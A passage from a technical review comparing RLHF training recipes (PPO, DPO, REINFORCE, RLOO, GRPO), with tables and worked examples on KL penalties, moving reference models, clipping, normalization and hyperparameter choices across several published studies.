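The third addition changes what the KL penalty protects. Instead of keeping the reference model frozen, the program regularly shifts its weights slightly toward the policy's:

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

Here θ is the policy's weights and η is a number just below 1. The reference model's weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's, in which recent versions count most. With η = 0.99, the gap between the two would halve in 69 steps if the policy stopped changing. Xu and colleagues did not list their value of η.

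Suppose the SFT model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy has raised it to 0.3. With β = 0.1 and a frozen reference, the penalty is 0.1 × log(0.3/0.1), or 0.11. If the reference has been updated and now gives the token 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.04. The policy can therefore move far from the SFT model with only a small penalty, as long as it moves slowly.

Xu and colleagues reasoned that a frozen reference keeps the policy too close to the SFT model when the task is hard. Their reward on APPS makes this plausible. A failed program scores 0, so its only reward is the KL penalty, which pushes the policy back toward the SFT model. This effect may be strong when most programs fail.

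Updating the reference model during training is riskier with a learned reward model, because the reference would gradually shift toward over-optimized answers and the penalty for them would shrink. Code tests are much harder to exploit than a reward model. Since the chat score barely changed, Xu and colleagues' results support a moving reference only for programming.

They credited the idea of averaging the reference model to InstructGPT, but the InstructGPT paper describes something different. In its appendix, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they applied "exponential moving averages of the weights", with a decay rate of 0.992, and computed the KL penalty from the supervised models that PPO started from. The passage doesn't mention an averaged reference. They probably averaged the policy's weights during training to get a smoother final model. Someone copying InstructGPT's settings would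 therefore keep the reference frozen.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) later provided a cleaner comparison of frozen and moving references, though not for PPO or chat. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the critic with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Switching from a frozen to a moving reference raised average accuracy on seven question sets from 31.2 to 34.8 percent.

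In Zhang and Ba's experiments, how the KL penalty was applied seemed to matter even more. WARP, a 2024 method that also uses a moving reference, reached only 10.6 percent. It adds the penalty to the reward, so each token is also penalized for the divergence of all later tokens. Zhang and Ba put the penalty in the loss, where each token is penalized only for its own divergence. They concluded that penalizing tokens for later divergence does not help on long reasoning tasks. WARP and GRPO differ in other respects, so the gap between them doesn't isolate this effect. The effect is still relevant to PPO because the PPO recipes also add the penalty to the reward, and with λ = 1 every later penalty counts in full.

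### How strong should the KL penalty be?

Xu and colleagues also varied β. The APPS figures are averages over the three levels of difficulty, for the 13B model.

| β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, chat score | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO, chat score | not possible | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| PPO, APPS | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |

Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the chat score far more than removing the penalty altogether. It also had a much larger effect than all three additions combined, which had raised the score by 0.012. Anyone tuning PPO for chat in a similar way would gain more from getting β roughly right than from adding a moving reference.

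The small loss at β = 0 could be consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that long runs need a KL penalty, because Xu and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored highest on validation data. If a run without a penalty improved and then collapsed, they would have kept a version from before the collapse. The sweep shows how good a policy can get at each β but gives little evidence about how long training stays stable.

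The best β also depends on the other settings. The β sweep evidently used a moving reference model, because its chat score at β = 0.1 matches that of the full recipe. A moving reference weakens the KL penalty at any given β, so β = 0.1 might already be too strong with a frozen reference.

### The same comparisons for both methods

Two months later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) published a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one copy of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, with DPO and another with PPO. PPO used prompts from the same dataset and a reward model trained on it. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks.

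PPO had the higher overall score on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

| Training data | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | +0.3 |
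| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 | +0.7 |

The overall score also includes factual knowledge and instruction following, where PPO and direct preference optimization scored nearly the same. Ivison and colleagues found the overall difference statistically significant.

Coding is the only category in which PPO beat DPO on every dataset. The SFT model that both methods started from scored 45.1 on coding, while the PPO models averaged 46.4 and the DPO models 43.5. More than half of PPO's 2.9-point lead therefore comes from DPO making the model worse at coding.

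PPO's safety gain over DPO comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of votes by visitors to a public website. Training on it made both models less safe than the SFT model, which scored 91.8, but DPO fell further, to 67.3, while PPO fell to 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO on average. Another dataset, Nectar, accounts for most of PPO's gain in reasoning and much of its loss in truthfulness, though PPO was less truthful than DPO on four of the five datasets.

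Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models more often wrote out their reasoning step by step, even without an example to follow. They suggested that this could explain the improvement in reasoning.

The dataset mattered much more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Switching to PPO on the best dataset raised the score from 61.0 to 62.2, and using a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 62.8.

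### PPO with a small batch

Ivison and colleagues beat DPO with a recipe that has only one of Xu and colleagues' three additions:

| | Xu and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage normalization | yes | yes |
| Answers per round | 512 | 64 |
| Minibatches per round | 4 | 1 |
| Reference model | moving | frozen |
| Policy learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes over the prompts | 5 for chat, 16 for code | 1 |
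| λ | 1 | 0.95 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with a 70B reward model |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Reward scores | clipped at 20 | not rescaled or clipped |
| Longest answer | 256 tokens for chat, 1,024 for code | 1,024 tokens |

A batch of 64 can therefore be large enough. Ivison and colleagues used it successfully with a learning rate ten times lower than Xu and colleagues' default and only one pass over the prompts. The tasks also differed, since Ivison and colleagues trained on general chat data, where Xu and colleagues had also found no benefit from a larger batch.

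Some of the listed settings do very little. Xu and colleagues' clipping limit of 20 could not affect their APPS runs, where the highest reward was 10. They also normalized the critic's values but did not report runs without this step. In Ivison and colleagues' recipe, the policy makes one update per round and then samples new answers, so the probability ratio is always 1 when PPO computes the update, and clipping it has no effect.

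Ivison and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model and gave unfinished answers a large negative reward, such as −10. They left the reward scores on their original scale and found PPO robust to differences in scale between reward models. They also normalized advantages because other implementations did, but reported no runs without this step. Normalization probably contributes to the robustness by removing the overall scale of the advantages. The reward model's scale still affects the balance between the score and the KL penalty, so the right β depends on it.

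### Larger rounds and repeated passes

They tested larger rounds mainly to save time. Sampling answers took more than 95 percent of the training time, and a GPU or similar chip can sample many answers at once almost as quickly as a few. All the runs below made the same number of updates.

| Prompts per round | Answers per prompt | Answers per update | Training time | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
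| 64 | 1 | 64 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 64 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 128 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 256 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

These experiments changed different things from Xu and colleagues' test, which may explain why the results appear opposite. In the second row, each update still uses 64 answers. The larger round means that the policy makes eight updates before it samples again, so the later updates use answers from an outdated policy. The last row is closer to Xu and colleagues' test because each update uses four times as many answers, but the policy makes four updates per round, so the later ones also use old answers.

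The differences are also small. The setup in the first row scored 62.2 in the main comparison with DPO and 61.7 here. That 0.5-point gap, which may reflect ordinary variation between runs, is almost as large as the penalty for using larger rounds and not much smaller than PPO's average lead over DPO.

The first attempt at larger rounds had gone much worse. Like most PPO programs, it computed the old probabilities and the critic's predictions once per round. Training became severely unstable, and the researchers found that the critic was learning too slowly to give reliable advantages. Recomputing the old probabilities and the critic's predictions just before each minibatch fixed the problem. All the larger-round runs in the table depend on this change.

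Making several passes over each batch of answers also destabilized training. Huang and colleagues had made four passes without trouble in most of their summarization runs, but their answers were at most 53 tokens long. Making more than one pass over the full set of prompts did not improve results overall and sometimes caused a collapse.

PPO can still perform poorly when researchers put less effort into it. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that, in preliminary tests, PPO was sensitive to its settings and did worse than other methods that sample new answers. The PPO runs used four passes over each batch, a β of 0.03 and a penalty of 1 for a missing EOS token. The paper doesn't compare different PPO settings, so it isn't clear whether the four passes caused the poor results.

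### The best setting depends on the benchmark

Ivison and colleagues tried values of the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.05. With a 13B reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β decreased. With a 70B reward model, the policy did better with a weaker penalty, so they used β = 0.0325. Larger reward models are harder to exploit, so the policy can safely move further from the SFT model.

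Scores on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge, were highest at the lowest β. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing harder against them also raised the judge's scores. Scores on grade-school math problems fell at that setting, so a team that tuned β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have chosen a policy that was worse at math.

Training length involved the same trade-off. In a run of three passes over the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose throughout, but math scores peaked after one pass, and scores for following precise instructions, such as writing more than 400 words, peaked after half a pass.

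PPO outperformed DPO but also required considerably more computing. Training a 13B policy with a 13B reward model on UltraFeedback took about three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, after roughly 10 hours of training the reward model. DPO took 9 hours on the same data.

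## How much of PPO can be removed?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) simplifies training by giving up reinforcement learning. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Cohere, kept reinforcement learning but simplified PPO. In *Back to Basics* (February 2024), they argued that several parts of PPO guard against problems that a pretrained language model rarely has. They removed these parts until they reached REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 with no critic and no clipping, and reported that the simpler versions beat PPO. Later experiments support much of this simplification, but the original comparison probably used a weaker version of PPO than it needed to.

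### Why a language model may not need the safeguards

A simulated robot's policy starts with random weights, so its early behavior is erratic and its gradients are noisy. One bad update can ruin the policy, which then collects worse data. PPO reduces this risk with clipping and with a λ below 1, which makes the gradients less noisy but adds some bias from the critic.

In RLHF, the policy already writes sensible text when PPO begins. Ahmadian and colleagues measured how predictable such a model is, using a fine-tuned Llama 7B. After the first token of an answer, the model assigned about 60 percent of the probability to its top token at each step, and more than 90 percent to its top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

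Predictable tokens produce small gradients. Increasing the log-probability of a token with probability p pushes up its logit in proportion to 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a token picked at random from 32,000 but only 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95. Most tokens in a fluent answer are predictable, so they add little noise. Earlier studies had found that REINFORCE failed on text because of its high variance, but Ahmadian and colleagues pointed out that those studies started from random or weak models.

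"Back to Basics" (2024) concluded that reducing the variance of the gradient estimates further was not worth the bias it introduced. Low entropy alone doesn't establish this, because sampled answers and their scores can still differ widely. For example, a policy that picks its top choice 60 percent of the time would do so for 50 tokens in a row in less than one in 100 billion answers.

### Testing λ and clipping

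The team tested the trade-off by training Llama 7B with PPO on the HH-RLHF dialogue data, with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward during training was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased.

This supports relying on the observed reward if the variance was so low that reducing it brought no benefit, as Ahmadian and colleagues argued, but the critic may instead have been poor. A poor critic would produce the same ranking, because its errors do the most damage at low λ. Zheng and colleagues trained their critic before they began updating the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues did not report doing this, nor did they test whether a better critic would make a lower λ competitive.

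At λ = 1, PPO still subtracts the critic's prediction from the observed reward, and a good prediction reduces noise. The test therefore doesn't show that PPO can do without a critic.

In another test on the same model and data, the researchers turned off clipping for both the policy's ratio and the critic's loss. The reward curve barely changed, which agrees with PPO-max's finding that ratio clipping matters little. Across all their models and datasets, clipping affected the loss less than 5 percent of the time on average. Because they removed both together, a benefit from removing one could have hidden harm from removing the other.

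The low clipping rate also depends on the training settings. The runs used only two updates per batch and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. Every probability ratio starts at 1 on a new batch, so apart from rounding errors, only the second update can trigger clipping. More updates per batch or a higher learning rate would move the policy further, and clipping could then matter more.

### REINFORCE and the leave-one-out baseline

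REINFORCE, as Ahmadian and colleagues used it, treats the whole answer as one action instead of treating each token separately, as PPO does. The reward R(x, y) is the reward model's score minus β times the log-ratio for the whole answer. Training follows the average of

( R(x, y) − b ) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of the answer. The number b is a baseline. An answer that scores above b becomes more likely, and one that scores below b becomes less likely.

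Any baseline b that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers is zero. That average is still zero when multiplied by b. A good baseline also makes individual gradients less noisy.

In the three-token example from the introduction to PPO, the rewards totaled 0.975, and PPO with λ = 1 gave the tokens advantages of 0.475, 0.385 and 0.18. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.5 gives all three the same advantage, 0.475, so it needs no predictions for unfinished answers.

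The simplest baseline is the average reward over the training run so far, which takes no account of how hard each prompt is. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, samples k answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

gradient = (1/k) · Σᵢ [ Rᵢ − (1/(k−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ ] · ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

Suppose four answers to one prompt receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6:

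| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Average of the other three | 3.67 | 3.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Advantage | −2.67 | −1.33 | 0 | 4 |

Training raises the probability of answer 4, lowers the probabilities of answers 1 and 2, and gets no signal from answer 3. If the baseline were instead a running average of 1, the advantages would be 0, 1, 2 and 5, and training would reinforce answer 2 even though it is worse than usual for this prompt.

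Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer. Subtracting the average of all four rewards would give −2, −1, 0 and 3, which are the leave-one-out advantages multiplied by 3/4. For a fixed k, the two versions differ only in scale.

With two answers per prompt, RLOO resembles training on a preference pair. It raises the log-probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, weighting each change by half the difference in reward. Unlike DPO, it samples both answers from the current policy.

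ReMax, which Li, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023, also reduces variance by generating extra answers. Ahmadian and colleagues preferred RLOO because it trains on every answer it samples.

### Where the gains came from

The main comparison used Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and HH-RLHF dialogue. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the original answer in the dataset. For each method, the researchers reported the version with the highest reward on test prompts. Besides the algorithms above, they tested RAFT, which samples k answers and trains the policy to imitate only the best one.

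| Win rate | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

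The headline result of "Back to Basics" is that vanilla policy gradient, which works like PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping, beats PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent. The paper's win rates put the lead at 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 percentage points. Vanilla policy gradient still trains a critic as its baseline, so this result doesn't show whether the critic can be removed.

In the next row of the table, replacing the critic with a running average and treating the answer as a single action added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not report repeated runs. On one dataset, RLOO did 3.9 points worse with four answers than with two. These results still favor dropping the critic, because a method that needs one fewer model did about as well.

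Sampling several answers per prompt brought a larger gain. RLOO with two answers per prompt beat REINFORCE by 3.5 to 9.7 points, and with four it beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. Part of this gain may come from extra data. The number of training steps stayed the same, so RLOO with four answers per prompt trained on four times as many answers as the methods that sampled one.

RAFT simplifies training even further, but it did worse than RLOO at the same k in all six comparisons. It learns nothing from the answers it discards, and it depends heavily on ranking the best one correctly. Adding random noise to the rewards hurt RAFT's performance much more than RLOO's. This test did not include PPO, so it doesn't show that RLOO handles noise better than PPO.

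### How well was PPO tuned?

The appendix gives these settings for the reinforcement learning runs:

| | TL;DR, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per round | 512 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Answers per update | 256 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Length of training | 600 steps | 393 steps | 2 passes over the prompts |
| β | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

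The researchers chose PPO's learning rate from only two values, 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵. For RLOO and RAFT they also considered 2 × 10⁻⁵, but they settled on 1 × 10⁻⁶ for every method. The appendix doesn't give PPO's λ, its clipping limit or the critic's learning rate. It also doesn't specify how the researchers initialized the critic or whether they normalized advantages.

The unreported λ matters most, because the team found that λ = 1 gave the highest reward and that clipping made little difference. PPO with λ = 1 should therefore perform about as well as vanilla policy gradient. The PPO baseline was 20 points behind vanilla policy gradient on Llama, so it probably used a lower λ. If the team had tuned PPO according to its own findings, REINFORCE would have led by a few points at most.

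The Llama PPO model also wrote unusually short answers, averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with k = 4. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, it replied in one sentence that this can cause soreness or injury. The RLOO model also explained the cause and advised stretching gradually. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, so brevity probably lowered PPO's win rate. The cause of the short answers is unclear. Reward whitening had shortened Huang and colleagues' summaries, but Ahmadian and colleagues do not say whether they used it.

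Results from other groups also suggest that Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO was a weak baseline. On HH-RLHF, it lost to DPO by 9.8 points with Pythia and 29.9 points with Llama. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, even baseline PPO scored higher than DPO.

On TL;DR, Huang and colleagues' PPO model won nearly 80 percent of its comparisons, while Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO model of the same size won 67.6 percent, though the two papers used different judges. Huang and colleagues also trained for much longer, using 1 million answers and about 7,800 updates, while Ahmadian and colleagues' 600 steps amount to at most 307,000 answers and 1,200 updates. Short training could hurt PPO more than REINFORCE, because PPO has to train its critic at the same time.

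### A replication with a stronger PPO

Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (June 2024) introduced a version of RLOO for TRL, the company's open training library. The developers started from Huang and colleagues' SFT and reward models so they could compare RLOO with a PPO recipe that already worked well on TL;DR.

With two answers per prompt (k = 2), the developers' 6.9B RLOO model won 78.7 percent of comparisons with human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4. That was 4.5 points more than Ahmadian and colleagues had achieved with the same k. The 1B model won 40.1 percent, up from 21.3 percent for its SFT model. The developers described RLOO as competitive with PPO, so they did not reproduce the 10-point lead over PPO that Ahmadian and colleagues had found on this task with k = 4.

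The savings in memory and time were clearer. RLOO keeps three models in memory instead of PPO's four, and it used 50 to 70 percent less GPU memory. It ran twice as fast as PPO with the 1B model and up to three times as fast with the 6.9B model. The speedup depends on the training system. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, sampling answers took more than 95 percent of the time, so removing the critic would have saved little time.

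Hugging Face's program implements RLOO with PPO's loss. This works because the gradient of the ratio ρ is ρ · ∇ log π. When the policy hasn't changed since it generated the answer, ρ = 1, so the gradient of ρ times the advantage is the REINFORCE gradient. With one update per round, RLOO and PPO therefore differ only in how they calculate the advantage.

Keeping PPO's loss meant keeping its clipping, which caused an unexpected problem. The program used bf16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory but rounds heavily, so the probabilities computed during generation differed slightly from those computed during training, even before any update. This mismatch made clipping discard about 3 percent of each batch for PPO and 20 to 40 percent for RLOO.

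Rounding errors affect RLOO more because it uses one ratio for the whole answer, so the errors accumulate across tokens. In the developers' example, the errors in the token ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the errors were independent, the ratio for a 50-token answer would have a standard deviation of about 0.36 on a log scale and would fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in about 57 percent of answers. Clipping blocks an update only when the error is in the direction the advantage favors, which happens in about half of those cases. It would therefore block updates for a little under 30 percent of answers, in line with what the developers saw.

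The most extreme example seems to be a mistake. It shows a ratio of 12.19 for one short answer, but the calculation compares the sum of nine log-probabilities from training with the sum of ten from generation. Without the extra token, the ratio is close to 1.

The developers' main evidence that rounding caused the clipping is that the share of clipped data hardly changed when they made more updates per batch. If the policy's own movement had been the cause, more updates should have increased that share. RLOO matched PPO despite losing this data, which suggests that clipping whole answers is wasteful here and that higher precision, or no clipping, might improve RLOO.

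### A wider comparison of algorithms

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested Ahmadian and colleagues' conclusion with a larger search. The team, mostly from Google Research, had covered sixteen algorithms in a workshop paper, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*. For the full study, they did more than 3,500 training runs with Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, trying three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations per algorithm. They then used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to compare the best versions with the SFT model.

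| Win rate against the SFT model | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, with new answers during training | 69% | 69% |

Spangher and colleagues do not say whether REINFORCE's baseline came from a trained model, so REINFORCE without a baseline and GRPO are clearer tests of removing the critic. Both beat PPO on both tasks. GRPO, like RLOO, compares several answers to the same prompt. Actor-critic, an older method that also trains a critic, scored about the same as PPO.

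On TL;DR, the gap between PPO and REINFORCE with a baseline was 11 points across 200 prompts. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 45. The researchers estimated that the judge was right only 70 percent of the time, which makes the size of the gap more uncertain.

The hyperparameter search was broader than Ahmadian and colleagues', but it also left out the settings most likely to help PPO. It covered the policy's learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but not λ, the critic's learning rate or the number of updates per batch. PPO's best run on TL;DR used a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, while REINFORCE did best at 1. This may mean that something else in the PPO setup was wrong. The study confirms that simple methods can work well with modest tuning, but does not show how they compare with a carefully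 tuned PPO.

### Is training stable without a critic?

Hou, Du and colleagues reported in *Does RLHF Scale?* (December 2024) that methods without a critic were less stable than PPO. They trained GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of chat, math and programming.

They fixed this by shrinking negative rewards. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, subtracted the average reward and divided by the standard deviation. They then multiplied every negative result by a constant α below 1. With the four rewards from the RLOO example and an α of 0.5, the calculation is:

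| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| After normalization | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |
| After shrinking | −0.53 | −0.27 | 0 | 1.60 |

Penalizing a bad answer lowers its probability without specifying a better one, so the probability can move to something worse. Hou and colleagues borrowed this concern from research on DPO. Shrinking the penalties makes training depend more on successful answers, but the average of the four values is then no longer zero, so training also tends to reinforce whatever the policy already writes.

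With this change, GRPO and PPO scored almost the same. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of math, science, programming and general knowledge. The SFT model scored 50.7.

| Reward model and answers per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9B, 4 answers | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 32B, 4 answers | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 9B, 16 answers | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B, 16 answers | 53.6 | 53.9 |

PPO also sampled several answers per prompt and used the same normalization, so it compared answers even without the critic. This makes the test fairer to PPO than Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison, in which only some methods had several answers. The critic did not raise the final scores, but PPO's reward increased more steadily than GRPO's. GRPO moved further from the SFT model. Its answers also lengthened more, which could be a problem for chat, where reward models and judges often favor long answers. Hou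 and colleagues compared the two algorithms only on the five benchmarks, none of which measures the quality of open-ended conversation.

The number of updates per batch of answers may explain why Hou and colleagues saw instability and Ahmadian and colleagues did not. Hou and colleagues collected answers to 1,024 prompts per round and trained on the answers to 128 of them in each update, so the policy changed eight times before it sampled again. Ahmadian and colleagues made two updates per batch. Their case for removing PPO's safeguards assumes that the policy stays close to the version that wrote the answers, which becomes less true with each update. Neither group varied the number of updates to test this.

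## Where do the recipes contradict one another?

In this table, "kept" means a recipe uses a component, and "dropped" means it leaves it out. "Untested" means the researchers reported neither using the component nor trying it. An asterisk marks a choice the researchers compared with at least one alternative. The two reproductions are the 2023 copy of OpenAI's 2019 code and the 2024 reconstruction of OpenAI's summarization system.

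| | PPO-max | 2019 reproduction | Summarization reproduction | Xu and colleagues | Ahmadian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score normalization, before the KL penalty | Kept*, running mean and standard deviation, then clipping | Kept, set once to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Kept in part, mean only | Dropped, clipping at 20 instead | Untested |
| Reward whitening, after the KL penalty | Untested | Kept | Optional* | Untested | Untested |
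| Advantage normalization | Apparently dropped* | Kept | Kept | Kept*, with the critic's values normalized too | Possibly dropped* |
| KL penalty | Kept*, β = 0.05 | Kept, adaptive, starting at β = 0.15 | Kept, β = 0.05 | Kept*, β = 0.1 | Kept, β = 0.03 or 0.10 |
| Moving reference model | Untested | Untested | Untested | Kept* | Untested |
| Critic | Kept, copied from the reward model* | Kept, new output layer of zeros on the policy | Kept, copied from the reward model | Kept, starting weights not listed | Dropped* |
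| Critic pre-training | Kept* | Untested | Untested | Untested | Dropped with the critic |
| λ | Kept*, 0.9 | Kept, value not listed | Kept, 0.95 | Kept, 1 | Dropped, after PPO did best at 1* |
| Ratio clipping | Optional*, little effect | Kept, 0.2 | Kept, 0.2 | Kept, limit not listed | Dropped* |
| Clipping of the critic's loss | Kept* | Kept | Kept, 0.2 | Kept | Dropped* |
| Answers per round | 128 | 512 | 512 | 512* | 512 or 2,048 |
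| Updates per round | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Rule for unfinished answers | Untested | Kept, −1 without a period | Kept, −1 without an EOS token | Untested | Dropped, long prompts removed instead |

All five recipes keep a KL penalty but agree on little else. Few of these differences come from experiments that gave opposite results, since most cells in the table have no asterisk.

Llama 2-Chat, Meta's family of open chat models, offers an outside check. Touvron, Martin and colleagues described its training in *Llama 2* in July 2023, the month PPO-max appeared. Their PPO settings were:

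- 512 answers per round, in minibatches of 64, with one update on each
- a constant learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶
- ratio clipping at 0.2
- reward-model scores whitened before the KL penalty
- β = 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models, and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models
- 200 to 400 rounds, with early stopping based on held-out prompts

Meta's list leaves out λ, the critic's starting weights and any rule for unfinished answers. The listed settings worked for one well-funded team, but Meta published no comparisons to show which of them were necessary.

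### What should be normalized?

PPO-max normalizes rewards, OpenAI's 2019 code whitens both rewards and advantages, and Xu and colleagues normalize advantages and the critic's values. Zheng and colleagues treated normalizing rewards and normalizing advantages as alternatives because they expected similar effects. But these operations come at different points in the calculation and change different things.

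Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, β is 0.1, and the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 2. Drift here means an answer's total log-ratio to the reference model.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 2 | A |
| Drift | 30 | 0 | |
| Score minus penalty | 3 | 2 | A |
| Score divided by 2, then minus penalty | 0 | 1 | B |
| Score minus penalty, then divided by 2 | 1.5 | 1 | A |

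PPO-max normalizes the reward model's score before subtracting the KL penalty, and this can change which answer the policy should prefer. OpenAI's code whitens the reward after subtracting the penalty, which rescales the score and penalty together and keeps their balance the same. Advantage normalization comes later and mainly affects the size of the policy's update.

OpenAI whitens both rewards and advantages, and the two steps overlap. Dividing all rewards by a constant shrinks the advantages by the same factor once the critic has learned the new scale, and normalizing the advantages then undoes the change. Reward whitening still gives the critic a more convenient scale, but it also adds a constant to each token's reward, which may have shortened the summaries.

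The Adam optimizer also cancels most of any constant scale, because it divides each gradient by a running average of its size. The main benefit of advantage normalization may therefore be that it evens out differences between batches. Take programming, where a correct program earns 10 and a failed one earns 0, and suppose the critic always predicts the batch's average reward:

| | 1 success in 64 | 32 successes in 64 |
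|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a success | 9.84 | 5 |
| Advantage of a failure | −0.16 | −5 |
| Standard deviation of advantages | 1.24 | 5 |
| Normalized advantage of a success | 7.94 | 1 |
| Normalized advantage of a failure | −0.13 | −1 |

Before normalization, the typical advantage in the second batch is about four times as large as in the first. Normalization gives both batches the same overall weight, so the policy learns more from a rare success. Chat scores probably vary by similar amounts from batch to batch, so normalization changes less. This would explain why advantage normalization greatly improved Xu and colleagues' results on programming but hardly changed them on chat, though they did not test this explanation.

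Ahmadian and colleagues may also have found that advantage normalization has little effect on chat. In the caption to their reward curves, they mention removing "loss normalization" without harm, but they don't define the term, so it may not mean advantage normalization.

PPO-max is harder to reconcile with its own evidence because it pairs normalized rewards with a clipped critic loss, which is neither of the two combinations that Zheng and colleagues found to converge. They reported that changing the advantages conflicts with clipping the critic's loss. PPO-max apparently avoids that conflict by leaving the advantages alone.

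Zheng and colleagues' warning against combining advantage normalization with a clipped critic loss conflicts with the other three recipes. Both reproductions and Xu and colleagues used the combination, and all three trained successfully. Xu and colleagues got better results after adding advantage normalization to PPO with a clipped critic loss, so the combination is not unstable in general. The results may differ because Zheng and colleagues also clipped the advantages, which the other three recipes apparently did not do. None of the three reported a run without critic loss clipping, so their success doesn't show that it helped.

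### Equal values of β can have different effects

PPO-max and the summarization reproduction both use β = 0.05, but PPO-max's penalty is stronger because it divides scores by their standard deviation, σ, first. With D for an answer's drift, the total reward is

R/σ − β·D = (1/σ) · ( R − βσ·D )

The factor 1/σ outside the parentheses applies to every answer equally, so it doesn't change which answers are better. In the units of the original scores, the penalty's coefficient is therefore βσ. If σ is 2, a β of 0.05 on normalized scores has the same effect as a β of 0.1 on the original scores. Subtracting the mean score doesn't change the coefficient, because it changes every answer's total by the same amount.

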